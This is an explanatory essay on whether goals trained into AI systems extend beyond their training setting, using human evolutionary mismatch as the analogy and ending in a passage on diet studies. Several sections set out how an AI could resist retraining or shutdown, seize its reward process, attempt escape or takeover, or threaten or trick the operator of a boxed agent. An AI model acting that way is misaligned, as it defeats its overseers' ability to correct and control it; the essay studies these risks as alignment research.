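# Human drives outside their ancestral environment, and what they show about the reach of goals trained into AI

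## The argument from human evolution

The human desire for social approval evolved among ancestors who lived in small bands, where the opinions that mattered were those of people nearby. Today someone can post a video on social media and win the approval of millions of strangers, most of them far away, and many people work hard to do so. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use social approval as their example of a human goal that now extends beyond the setting in which it evolved, and add that some people also seek approval across generations.

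Some writers on AI treat cases like this as evidence about the AI systems now being built. Developers also train these systems in conditions much narrower than those the systems later work in. If a desire that evolved in small bands can come to concern millions of strangers, then a goal that an AI system learns in a closed training environment might come to concern things well outside it. Whether this follows depends on what made human drives extend to new objects, and on whether AI training resembles natural selection in that respect.

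### Selection and training

Natural selection makes a heritable trait more common when individuals who have it tend to survive and reproduce more than those who don't. Biologists measure success by inclusive fitness, which is how far an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives' offspring. A woman who helps raise her sister's children adds to her inclusive fitness because the children share many of her genes.

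An animal can score well on this measure without caring about it. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives the example of squirrels. It is part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Squirrels with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived more winters, so the instinct spread. A squirrel could in principle store nuts as part of a plan to have descendants, but it would need a brain that understood winter, food and mating, and its ancestors had to survive winters long before any such brain existed. Squirrels hoard because they want to hoard, which is an example of a proxy drive, a motivation aimed at something that went with fitness in the conditions where selection shaped it. That range of past conditions is the drive's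 ancestral environment, which is not one place or date and can differ from drive to drive.

Current AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. In gradient-based training, a program scores the network on a task, works out which way a small change to each weight would improve the score, and changes each weight slightly in that direction. A weight *w* becomes *w* + η(∂*S*/∂*w*), where *S* is the score, ∂*S*/∂*w* is how fast the score rises as *w* rises, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this billions of times, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The resulting network works, but nobody has designed its internal workings. Kraus (2025) remarks in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that no one can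 look at 500 billion numbers and see what behaviour they add up to.

The score is often a reward, the number that reinforcement learning uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. Suppose developers want a system that repairs software. They put it in a sandbox, a training environment meant to have no connection to the outside world, and give it a broken program. A checker runs some tests and issues a reward of 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes whatever led to the 1 more likely, but that does not mean the system wants the 1. A commenter in the forum discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent* says that a trained model need not aim at its reward, or even know what the reward is. The commenter presents this as a point about learning algorithms in general, with evolution as one example among others.

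An episode is the stretch of activity over which training counts reward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more exact definition in *Scheming AIs* (2023). The episode ends at the earliest moment for which training would never penalise a system for ignoring everything its actions cause after that moment. In the software example, the episode ends when the checker reports, so whether the repaired program still runs next year doesn't affect the reward.

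Ngo and colleagues use "goal" to mean an outcome that a system favours, in the sense that it consistently picks actions by predicting whether they will bring that outcome about. This definition does not require the system to have feelings. A chess program has the goal of winning in roughly this sense.

### Why reach matters for correction and shutdown

How far a goal reaches affects whether a system has any reason to resist correction or shutdown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", meaning that even a robot with a trivial errand has a reason to stay switched on. Ngo and colleagues point out that this reason lasts only until the coffee arrives, whereas a goal about the next ten years gives a reason to keep running for ten years. Such a goal also gives a reason to avoid retraining, since a retrained system might pursue something else.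 Carlsmith illustrates this with a toy case from earlier work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Trainers reward a robot for going to location A, but its goal is to be at B. The robot is trained for two episodes and then runs for three more without further updates. If its goal covers only the current episode, it goes straight to B and gets there once before training changes its goal. If its goal covers all five episodes, it does better to go to A twice, which keeps its goal intact, and then to B three times.

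A system whose goals don't extend beyond the current episode has much less to gain from outlasting it. Such a system could still behave badly, and Carlsmith expects one that cares only about reward in the episode to seize control of the reward process if it gets the chance. A long-term goal, meanwhile, need not lead to resistance, since the goal might be to stay under human control.

### Ngo's statement of 2020

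Richard Ngo, the first author of the 2022 paper, had made the argument from human evolution two years earlier. He expected training tasks to be smaller and shorter than many of the jobs people want AI to do, so training would not directly select for large-scale or long-term goals. He still thought it likely that the goals AI systems learned in training would generalise to larger scales, as human goals did. Our ancestors evolved in a fairly limited environment, and selection never significantly favoured people who cared about events several centuries away or on the far side of the planet. Yet people now spend whole careers trying to change the world through science, business or politics, and some hope to make a difference centuries or millennia from now.

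Ngo also suggested that this happens because an agent frames its goals in whatever concepts it has, and those concepts extend to new things. An agent trained in a simulation might carry its attitudes towards simulated objects over to real ones in a much larger world, much as a person pulled out of a simulation would presumably still want good food and close friends. Or the goal itself might be framed more broadly, so that an agent rewarded for gathering resources ends up with the goal of gathering as many as possible.

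The 2022 paper adds an argument from simplicity. "Follow instructions" is a simpler goal than "follow instructions up to a particular time step", so if training favours simple goals, as there is some reason to think it does, an AI may learn the goal without the time limit. Ngo and colleagues also note that an AI that runs only briefly may still have long-range goals. Humans live for decades but sometimes pursue projects that take centuries, by handing the work on to new generations. An AI system that runs for an hour could similarly launch copies of itself that share its goal.

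Ngo moved from humans to AI in a single comparison, without numbering his steps. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection shaped human drives in narrow conditions.
2. Those drives now reach far beyond those conditions.
3. The cause of this reach is general to capable learners and not peculiar to evolution.
4. Training on rewards inside a sandbox shares that cause.

Conclusion: developers should expect the goals that a system learns in a sandbox to reach outside it.

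The argument generalises from a single species, so its conclusion can only be an expectation, and Ngo presented it as one. The first two premises concern human history and psychology. Premise 2 is ambiguous, because "reach" can mean that something new triggers an old drive, as a sweetener does, or that the drive expands to cover more of the world, as when someone wants to be famous on every continent. Only the second kind of reach gives a system goals that depend on distant events.

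The argument depends mostly on premise 3, that the cause is general. Human ambition might have a narrower explanation. Ngo himself noted that evolution gave people a direct drive towards power, which makes it hard to tell how much of their influence-seeking comes from reasoning about large goals. He also observed that humanity took over the planet without anyone planning across centuries. It was enough for many individuals to each extend their influence a little, through a slightly better tool or a slightly longer journey.

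Some everyday human goals also stay small. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten, to be surer that at least one arrives, but almost nobody does. Ngo thought this was only partly to save money. In his view, people also think of the task as getting a coffee, not as making it as likely as possible that they get one. He saw no reason why an AI system could not treat all its goals this way. If so, being a capable learner is not enough to make a goal spread, and premise 3 has to include whatever else is needed.

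Training penalises neither a system that ignores what happens after the episode nor one that cares about it, provided both collect the same reward during the episode. Premise 4 therefore depends on something other than reward favouring the wider goal. Two candidates are the stretching of concepts that Ngo describes and the simplicity of unrestricted goals. Carlsmith thinks people move too quickly from a system that wants reward on the episode to one that wants reward for all time.

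### A different conclusion from the same history

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to argue for a different conclusion, which the title of chapter 4 of their book states as "You Don't Get What You Train For". The online *Resources for Chapter 4* discusses why training an AI to be helpful would leave it wanting the wrong things. The chapter relies mainly on a story, retold in the online *IABIED Book Review*, in which two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One reasons that because selection favours inclusive fitness, humans will care only about that, and will eat only for nourishment and have sex only for offspring. The other predicts that humans will have a mixture of drives that merely accompanied fitness, and will keep satisfying them for their own sake even after they understand what fitness is. Sucralose (a sweetener with no calories) and contraception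 show that the second alien is right.

Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the gap between what people wanted and what served them was small in their original environment but became large when technology improved. He and Yudkowsky expect the same of AI. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a hypothetical example from their book, in which training steers a system towards cheerful responses from users. A more capable version of the system would invent interactions it liked better than cheerful users or anything else available in training. They conclude that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

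This last step is much more contentious than the human history behind it. The forum post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates the modest claim that people regularly trade off fitness against other things from the disputed claim that an AI that valued goodness only as much as people value fitness would produce a poor future.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a trained system will have goals its developers did not intend. Ngo was predicting how much of the world those goals will cover. A goal can be wrong and still local, meaning roughly that its fulfilment depends only on things close to the agent. Carlsmith describes a model that gets reward for collecting gold coins during an episode. Because coins are the only gold objects around, the model may learn to collect gold things in general. If it is then moved to a place where gold cupcakes are easier to get than coins, it collects the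 cupcakes and earns less reward. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Yet the model's goal still covers only gold collected during the episode, and not anything that happens afterwards.

The human sweet tooth is similar. A drink sweetened with sucralose defeats the purpose for which selection favoured the taste, but it satisfies the drinker within seconds and in the drinker's own mouth. So this example, one of the chapter's main ones, supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument well but provides little evidence that goals widen.

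A nonlocal goal can also be the right one. Suppose a company trains a system on short business simulations, hoping it will learn to care about how a real firm does over many years. Ngo expected developers to seek this generalisation deliberately, because jobs like running a company require it. If they succeed, the system will have the intended goal, which extends years past anything in training. In a later essay on the book, Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting an AI to take control is about as strong when its long-term values are exactly right as when they are flawed. The company's system could therefore have a reason to resist shutdown in its sixth month even though its developers gave it the right goal.

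In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a handful of people may truly care about spreading their genes. Someone like that who donated to as many sperm banks as possible would be pursuing what natural selection favors, on a scale no ancestor could have managed. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, so such people are clearly rare.

Because the conclusions differ, an objection can weaken one without affecting the other. Carlsmith points out that selection could not have made humans pursue inclusive fitness as a goal, since nobody had the concept until recently, while AI systems learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human text. That is a reason to doubt that trained goals must come out wrong, but not a reason to expect them to be narrow in scope, since honesty applies outside a sandbox as readily as inside one.

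## Local and nonlocal goals

In *Locality of goals* (2020), the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi proposed measuring a goal's reach by how far from a system someone would have to look to check whether the goal had been achieved. For the goal "my sensor reads 23", they would only have to check the sensor. For "keep this room at 23 °C", they would have to check the room, and for "no deaths from cancer anywhere", the whole world.

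More exactly, a goal's locality is defined using a model of the world that includes the system. If *r* is the radius of the smallest ball, centred on the system, that contains all the information relevant to the goal, then locality is proportional to 1/*r*, so a larger ball means a less local goal. Shimi got the idea from distributed computing, where locality measures how far across a network a computer must gather information to work out its own output. He suggested that the model of the world might be a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Distance from the system can then be measured in steps of cause and effect instead of metres.

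If the model includes time, distance in time counts too. Shimi imagines a series of robots that like to twitch. One just twitches, another wants to twitch as much as possible in the next second, another in the next two seconds, and so on up to a robot that wants to twitch as much as possible over the whole future. The goals become less local along the series, although every twitch happens in the robot's own body. Shimi distinguishes locality from whether a goal is ever finished. Someone who wants an ice cream finishes that goal by eating one. Someone who wants there always to be an ice cream within four hours of the present has a goal that never ends, but it never concerns anything more than four hours away.

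A goal is local if its fulfilment depends only on things near the agent in space, time and causal connection. It is nonlocal if its fulfilment depends on things far from the agent or outside the training setting.

### What a goal is about

Measuring a goal's reach requires knowing what the goal is, which can be hard even for a thermostat. Shimi takes this example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attributed very simple beliefs and desires to thermostats. A basic thermostat has no concept of heat, and the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. On this view, its goal concerns only the state of its own sensor, and someone could satisfy that goal in winter by holding a lighter to the sensor while the room stayed cold. Dennett thought that adding a camera, a GPS position and some ability to reason would make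 the device suitable for fewer and fewer other jobs, until it made sense to say that its goal was about heat in this particular room.

Shimi credits Evan Hubinger with another way of sorting goals, which draws a boundary around the system. A goal can concern the system's input, like the basic thermostat's. It can concern the output, as with a robot that just twitches, or the internals, as with a very depressed person who wants only to feel good. It can also concern the environment beyond the boundary, as most human goals do. Many goals combine these types. Goals about input, output or internals tend to be very local, while a goal about the environment might cover a room or a galaxy.

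Local and nonlocal goals bring different dangers. According to a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted in the comments on *Locality of goals*, systems with extremely local goals are likely to tamper with their own inputs or internals, as in the example of the lighter and the thermostat, while systems with extremely nonlocal goals are likely to gather resources. The summary's example of a nonlocal goal is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that cares about paperclips anywhere in the universe.

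You usually can't tell which kind of goal an agent has by watching it. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a later essay that turns Hubinger's division into a formal model, makes this point. Suppose an agent has made observations *o* and picks the action *a* that maximises the expected value of *U*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the whole world. We can define another function, *u*(*o*, *a*) = E[*U*(*x*) | *o*, *a*], which is the average of *U* over all possible states of the world, given what the agent saw and did. An agent that maximises *u* makes the same choice every time, even though *u* depends only on the agent's own observations and actions, while *U* can depend on anything in the universe.

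The essay gives the example of Alice, who cares about the real world and refuses to enter perfect virtual-reality simulations. Her behavior would be the same if she cared only about what she observes and intensely disliked observing herself enter a simulation. The first description is simpler and therefore more likely, but her behavior can't confirm it. Similarly, a developer who has spent a month watching a system collect coins in a game doesn't know whether its goal is the coins or a high number on the score display.

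### Problems with a single number

A commenter on Shimi's post objected that the distance depends on the state of the world. "Keep this room above 23 degrees" is a fairly local goal unless the room is moved across the continent, or cut up and its parts scattered among several galaxies. The system's own memory could also end up across the galaxy. If the definition has to allow for the worst case, almost every goal about the environment has an unlimited radius, and the measure can only sort goals into two categories. One reply is to consider only circumstances that the system is likely to meet, which seems reasonable but makes locality a property of a goal in a situation and not of the goal alone.

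The commenter also pointed out that a single number doesn't distinguish between caring about something far away and caring about something large. A system that cares about the entire galaxy gets the same score as one that cares about a single vase on the galaxy's far side, though the second system might be satisfied once its vase was safe, while the first has a stake in everything that happens. Shimi had suggested placing the ball anywhere and adding its distance from the system to its radius, but this still combines distance and size. The commenter preferred to keep them separate, or to measure size by covering the relevant places with small balls and adding up their radii.

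How local a goal is may also depend on who checks whether it has been met. Suppose an engineer can confirm that a system has reached its goal by reading a memory chip 30 cm away, but the system itself has to check another chip 200 miles away. The commenter argued that the 200 miles matter, because they determine what the system tries to influence. The goal's reach also depends on how certain the system must be that it has succeeded. Someone who wants to be *certain* of having eaten an ice cream could search everywhere within reach and still not rule out an elaborate trick.

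Shimi called his definition a first exploration and far from a formalisation. The objections are a good reason to use "local" and "nonlocal" as rough descriptions, and to specify whether a nonlocal goal's object is far away, large or far in the future.

### Goals that outlast the episode

The most discussed boundary in AI training is one in time. A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after the period over which training applies pressure. Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, calls this period the "incentivized episode". If a training run starts on 1 January and finishes on 1 July, the period can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens after 1 July can affect any update to the network. It may be much shorter. He contrasts it with the "intuitive episode", the natural-seeming unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation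 with a user.

A toy case shows how the two can differ. Each day, an agent either takes 1 unit of reward for itself or gives 10 units to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. On any single day, taking is better by 1 unit. Over many days, always giving yields 10 units a day, while always taking yields 1. Carlsmith reports experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) on choices of this kind. Agents trained with a simple method called policy gradients learned to take. Agents trained with another method, Q-learning, sometimes learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though the programmers had set the method to ignore reward from future episodes.

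Carlsmith attributes this to Q-learning keeping a running average of the reward that followed each action. An agent in the habit of giving mostly gives on days when it has also just received 10 units, so giving gets a high average. A developer who relied on the word "episode" would have expected no pressure on the agent to care about the next day. People could make the same mistake about language models, which produce text one small piece at a time. Training pushes these models to do some computation that helps with later pieces as well as the next one, so the real episode is longer than a single piece.

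Carlsmith admits that the concept gets tricky in some cases. A company might reward a system now for decisions that its managers expect to raise profits years later. If the managers judge well enough, the system that earns the most reward could be one that aims at long-term profit. It then seems natural to say that training pushes the system towards that goal. Carlsmith still counts the goal as beyond-episode, because the later profits never influence the training.

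Carlsmith defines the episode as a stretch of calendar time, but a system in training may have no need to track calendar time. In *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*, he suggests that it might count steps in a simulation, words exchanged with a user, or clicks. Suppose an assistant learns that it has 100 clicks to finish a job. Those clicks could take a minute or a month, because simulations run at different speeds, training can pause and restart, and a user may wait a week before answering. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, since a goal stays within the episode only if its limits match calendar time.

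A goal can also be limited to the episode without referring to time. For example, a model might care that its answer to a question is honest but not care about anything the answer leads to.

### Goals held in context

Ngo's remark that people don't order ten coffees to be surer of getting one points to a limit on goals that has little to do with distance. A reader had asked him about a well-known thought experiment in which an AI, told to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, turns the solar system into a giant computer. Ngo answered that the story leaves out what it means to give an AI a goal. Suppose training rewards a system for solving maths problems, and the system can only think and never has a chance to seize resources. It may have learned to solve maths problems by any means possible, or to solve them by thinking about them, and it would behave the same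 way in training in either case.

Ngo gave the example of someone who wants to put a cup on a table. The person has a certain cup, a certain table and a range of ordinary actions in mind. If they somehow had to bring about world peace first, they would just leave the cup where it was. Ngo thought this was because concepts come with a context and people can tell when it has changed dramatically, not because the person has safe values. Some people do pursue goals as if these had an "ignore context" tag attached, and he was unsure which sort of goal AI training would produce by default. He thought the contextual sort was more natural for a task like managing one specific factory.

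Another reader objected that the two maths systems might have the same goal but differ in agency, since the one that seizes the galaxy considers a wider range of plans. If that is right, and the other system stays within its context only because it never considers plans outside it, its restraint could disappear as it becomes better at planning. If the context is instead part of its goal, a more capable version should still stay within it.

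### New triggers, new means, wider objects

A drive that operates outside the conditions that shaped it may have extended in any of three ways, only one of which makes its goal less local.

A new trigger is something that sets off a drive but was absent when the drive formed. Sucralose is a new trigger for the human sweet tooth, and gold cupcakes are one for Carlsmith's model, which learned to collect gold by collecting coins. In both cases, what satisfies the drive is still as close to the person or model in space and time as it was when the drive formed.

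New means are novel methods that serve an old goal. A hungry person who orders dinner on a phone relies on couriers and payment systems, but the goal is still to eat within the hour. Similarly, a reward-seeking AI system might seize control of its own reward process. Carlsmith, in *Why focus on schemers in particular?*, expects this only where it would bring the system more reward before the episode ends. The consequences could be serious for everyone else, but the system's goal would still not extend beyond the episode.

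A drive can widen to cover more of the world. Someone whose ancestors wanted the respect of their own band may want to be remembered in every country for centuries. In Carlsmith's machine example, developers train a model to collect gold coins, and it ends up wanting to get gold coins over all time. As long as the model doesn't know that other episodes exist, this goal performs just as well as wanting coins only in the present episode. He adds that the model needn't have started with a clearly limited goal. It might have had a mix of vague impulses toward coins, and settled on the wider goal only when it began to reflect on what it really wanted.

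A single case can involve more than one kind of extension. Someone who posts a video to win approval is using a new means, but whether the object of their goal has also widened depends on what would satisfy them. If fake likes would satisfy them as much as real ones, their goal is about a number on a screen, much as the thermostat's goal is about a sensor. If they would feel cheated by fake likes, their goal is about the opinions of people on other continents.

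### Acting outside for the sake of a local goal

A system whose goal stays local can still have a reason to interfere with the outside world. Suppose an agent wants coins in one level of a computer game and cares about nothing else. It can collect 100 coins if the computer stays on, but there is a 2% chance that a power cut will wipe out the level before it collects any. If the agent ignores this risk, it can expect 0.98 × 100 = 98 coins. But it can prevent the cut by messaging the building's electrician, which takes as long as collecting one coin. The agent sends the message because it then gets 99 coins for certain.

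In general, if there are *N* coins, the chance of a power cut is *p* and preventing it costs *c* coins, the agent expects (1 − *p*)*N* coins if it does nothing and *N* − *c* if it acts. It therefore acts whenever *c* is less than *pN*, and here *pN* is 2 coins. If the message costs one coin, it is worth sending even if it works only about half the time.

The agent's goal still concerns only the coins in the level, so a power cut after the level ends wouldn't matter to it. But during the level, a person about to switch off the computer threatens that goal just as a power cut would. The agent has a reason to stop that person if it expects to lose fewer coins by doing so than by letting the computer be switched off.

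The danger from a system that wants only reward within the episode depends partly on how long the episode is. Carlsmith notes that if no AI could seize control of its reward process for at least six months, such a system has no reason to try in a shorter episode. It might even report other AIs that were planning a takeover, if doing so earned it reward before the episode ended. Longer episodes are less reassuring, and *Scheming AIs* warns that the system could attempt an escape or a takeover to get its reward within the episode. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* similarly says that short-sighted agents in general would take over the world if they could do it fast enough.

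How easily the goal can be satisfied also matters. Carlsmith compares an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all time and space with one that has to make three to five paperclips before 5 pm today. The second AI can get over 99% of what it wants without doing anything drastic. But a sufficiently powerful system with an easily satisfied goal might still use enormous amounts of computing power to recheck an answer that was almost certainly right already. A goal can also extend further into the future than it appears to. If caring about the reward for one episode means wanting a number in some database never to change, the system has a reason to guard the database indefinitely.

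An agent that holds its goal in context, as Ngo describes, might never send the message to the electrician, because its goal is to collect coins by playing the level. The calculation applies to an agent that has information about the power supply, can affect it, and considers any action that would raise the expected number of coins.

### Boxed Myopic AI

One response is to arrange things so that an AI never gains anything by acting outside its local setting. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical agent designed for this purpose, called Boxed Myopic AI.

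1. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room, together with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.
2. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise its total reward for the current episode.
3. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens. The agent gets a reward of 0 for any steps that were left.
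4. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over. By then the agent has received all the reward that it cares about.

If the coin-collecting agent were in this room, with coins as its reward, it could prevent the power cut only by persuading the operator to find the electrician. The episode ends as soon as the operator opens the door, so the agent would lose every coin it hadn't yet collected. It could collect all the coins before sending the operator out, but it would then gain nothing from having the power on.

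The agent might still misbehave inside the room, for instance by giving the operator convincing but wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this failure dangerous, since people can discover the errors and try again. They are more concerned that the agent might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They reply that the agent could cause such damage only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

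A subtler problem is that the agent has to learn how its world works, and two hypotheses about its reward could fit its experience equally well. The reward could be the number that the operator enters or the number that the computer has stored. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two numbers have always been the same. But an agent that believed its reward was the stored number would still have a reason to influence the outside world, and might try to trick the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that would alter that number.

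Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory. Each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts observations and rewards. The program can use only ℓ cells of working memory during an episode, but unlimited memory between episodes. Before seeing any evidence, the agent gives each program a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, a program that needs ten extra cells starts with 1/1,024 of the weight it would otherwise have.

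A program must output the episode's rewards before the episode ends, so if those rewards depend on what the operator will do outside, it has to work out the outside events during the episode, which takes memory. A program whose rewards depend only on events in the room can keep the outside world frozen during the episode and update it between episodes. The memory penalty therefore favours this second kind of program. At the start of each episode, the agent picks the most probable program, given the evidence and the initial weights, and plans as if it were true.

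The agent also learns from a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn a lot from watching. The chance of the mentor stepping in falls towards zero over time, and Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They also prove a safety theorem, which is that if β is small enough, then with probability as close to 1 as desired, from some episode onwards the agent always plans with a program in which its rewards don't depend on outside events it caused during the episode.

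This result rests on strong assumptions. The programs that the agent considers must include the true description of the world, which requires a class of programs so large that no real computer could run the agent. Every sufficiently accurate program of the unwanted kind must also need more memory than the true one. To support this second assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at successful agents on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks and found that agents for larger environments used more memory. They offer this as a proof of concept, and it is fairly weak evidence about programs that describe the whole world. The theorem also requires that nobody has tampered with the computer and that no information leaves the room while the door is closed.

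The theorem also doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe, only that it probably does at some point. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem concerns an agent that maximises reward in the episode because its designers wrote that goal into its equations. A neural network trained in the same room would have whatever goal the training produced. Suppose it wanted coins over all time. It would still want coins after the episode ended and its reward stopped. It could collect every coin available without losing any reward, then use its final message to persuade the operator to go out and make more.

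## Taste and sex as proxies for fitness

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in 1992 that organisms execute adaptations rather than try to maximise fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier generations survive and reproduce. The human liking for sweet food is one, and it leads people to eat chocolate without considering how the sugar will affect their reproduction. Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* describes taste buds as adapted to a life of apples, roast rabbit and near-starvation, but now operating in a world of cheap chocolate and constant advertising.

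Our ancestors could choose fruit by its sweetness without knowing how it would affect their fitness, just as squirrels hoard nuts without planning to have descendants. They could taste sweetness in about a second, and when fruit and honey were the main sweet foods, sweetness was usually a good enough guide to a food's effect on fitness.

People who now understand fitness still don't seem to want it. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes a hypothetical offer of more descendants in exchange for giving up all enjoyment of the things you see. Someone who really cared about fitness would check the numbers and accept. Most people would be reluctant, for reasons unrelated to how many children they would have. The post concedes that such an offer may never arise, because selection has probably already found any small psychological change that would greatly raise fitness. But the thought experiment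 still shows that being human doesn't feel like working towards fitness.

### Old drives and new objects

In the 1990s the anthropologist Dan Sperber distinguished between the proper domain of a mental mechanism, which is the range of things it evolved to deal with, and its actual domain, which is everything around it that sets it off. The proper domain of sweet taste is energy-rich food such as ripe fruit. Its actual domain also includes the artificial sweetener sucralose and the sweet but poisonous berries of deadly nightshade. So the two domains probably never matched exactly, even in the ancestral environment, and industry has made the mismatch much larger.

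Some new objects trigger a drive more strongly than the natural ones do. The biologist Niko Tinbergen studied herring gull chicks, which peck at a red spot on a parent's bill to get food. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call an object like the rod a supernormal stimulus.

In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia flew to brown beer bottles discarded by the roadside and tried to mate with them. The bottles were much bigger than a female beetle and similar in colour, and they had rows of small bumps that caught the light much as the beetle's pitted wing covers do. A preference for large, brown, shiny, dimpled objects would have served males well as long as female beetles were the only such objects around.

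Biologists call cases like this evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait raised fitness in the conditions where it evolved but no longer does because those conditions have changed. Mismatch differs from a by-product, a trait that selection never favoured but that came along with something it did favour, as the navel came with the umbilical cord. Mismatch also differs from a learned preference. Babies pull a face at bitter tastes, yet many adults love coffee because they have learned to associate its taste with being awake.

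The differences matter for the argument about AI because premise 2 was that drives shaped in narrow conditions now reach far beyond them. A by-product can't support this, since selection never shaped it as a drive. A learned preference is also poor evidence, because it may have formed in the same surroundings where it now operates. An adult's love of coffee, for example, formed in a world full of coffee, so it doesn't show what happens to a drive outside the environment where it arose. It is often hard to tell how much of a preference selection supplied and how much the person learned. Food preferences illustrate this difficulty, and researchers have studied them experimentally.

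### Eating ultra-processed food

Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made mostly from cheap ingredients and additives, with little whole food in them. Some writers on nutrition think manufacturers have engineered these foods to be supernormal stimuli for the human appetite. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known experiment on how much of them people eat. Ten men and ten women lived on a hospital ward at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days, eating ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for two weeks, in random order. Both sets of meals contained about the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. The kitchen served about twice the calories each person needed, and the researchers told them to eat as much or as little as they liked.

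On average, people ate 508 kcal more per day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg in their two weeks on it and lost 0.9 kg in their two weeks on the unprocessed diet.

The details of this trial don't fit the pattern of the beetles and the bottles very well, although the two cases look alike. If ultra-processed food were a supernormal stimulus for taste, people should have liked it more than the other diet. They rated the two about equally pleasant, and the gap of roughly 5 points on a 100-point scale could easily be chance. They also ate almost the same amount of sugar on both, 93 g a day on the ultra-processed diet and 97 g on the other. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?*, a later paper on the causes of overeating, concludes that the trial did not confirm "hyperpalatability", an unnaturally strong appeal to the senses.

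Other differences may explain the extra calories. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 kcal a minute. The solid food in those meals also had about 85% more calories per gram. The researchers had matched the meals as a whole partly by dissolving fibre in the drinks, which make people feel less full than solid food does. Protein may have mattered too. People ate the same amount of protein on both diets, but it made up a slightly smaller share of the ultra-processed food. If people eat until they have had a certain amount of protein, they will eat more of everything else when their food contains a smaller share of it. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could account for at most about half of the difference.

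Human appetite may respond to vitamins and minerals as well as calories. In *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same trial to see which parts of each meal people had chosen. Leaving out drinks and snacks, all 20 people ate a greater weight of food on the unprocessed diet, 57% more on average, but took in about 330 fewer kcal a day. Over half of that weight had less than 1 kcal per gram, and most of this was fruit and vegetables. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people were trading off calories against vitamins and minerals, which they call "micronutrient deleveraging". They see this as a form of "nutritional intelligence", their broader term for choosing foods by the nutrients in them. If they are right, the appetite includes several proxy drives that partly balance each other. But they proposed this explanation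 after seeing the results, and from only 20 people, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

The trial was also short. Daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, though in the second week people still ate 459 kcal a day more than in the second week of the other diet. Each person spent one day a week in a sealed chamber that measured their metabolism, and on those days they ate about the same on both diets. *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten*, a 2026 article, warns against using the trial to predict weight over years. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* summarises UPDATE, a later British trial in which 55 people who were overweight or obese followed diets that met national healthy-eating guidelines. They lost about 2% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1% on ultra-processed food.

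So modern food leads people to eat more than they otherwise would, at least for a few weeks. This is reasonable evidence of mismatch, but weak evidence that modern food triggers a single drive, such as the liking for sweetness, more strongly than ancestral food did.

### Sugar in the gut

Experiments on mice also suggest that a liking for sweetness is only part of the drive for sugar. In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) gave mice a choice between a bottle of glucose, a sugar, in solution and a bottle of acesulfame K, a calorie-free sweetener. The researchers chose concentrations that made the two equally attractive, and at first the mice drank from both at a similar rate. After 48 hours they were drinking almost entirely from the sugar bottle.

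Mice that couldn't taste sweetness because they lacked a working receptor for it made the same switch. This suggests that the preference depends on something that happens after swallowing. The body seems to detect particular molecules rather than calories. When Tan and colleagues replaced the glucose with a similar molecule that mice can't use as fuel, the mice came to prefer that too. They developed no preference for fructose, which does provide calories.

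The researchers traced the signal from the gut along the vagus nerve to a group of neurons in the brainstem. They then did two experiments on these neurons.

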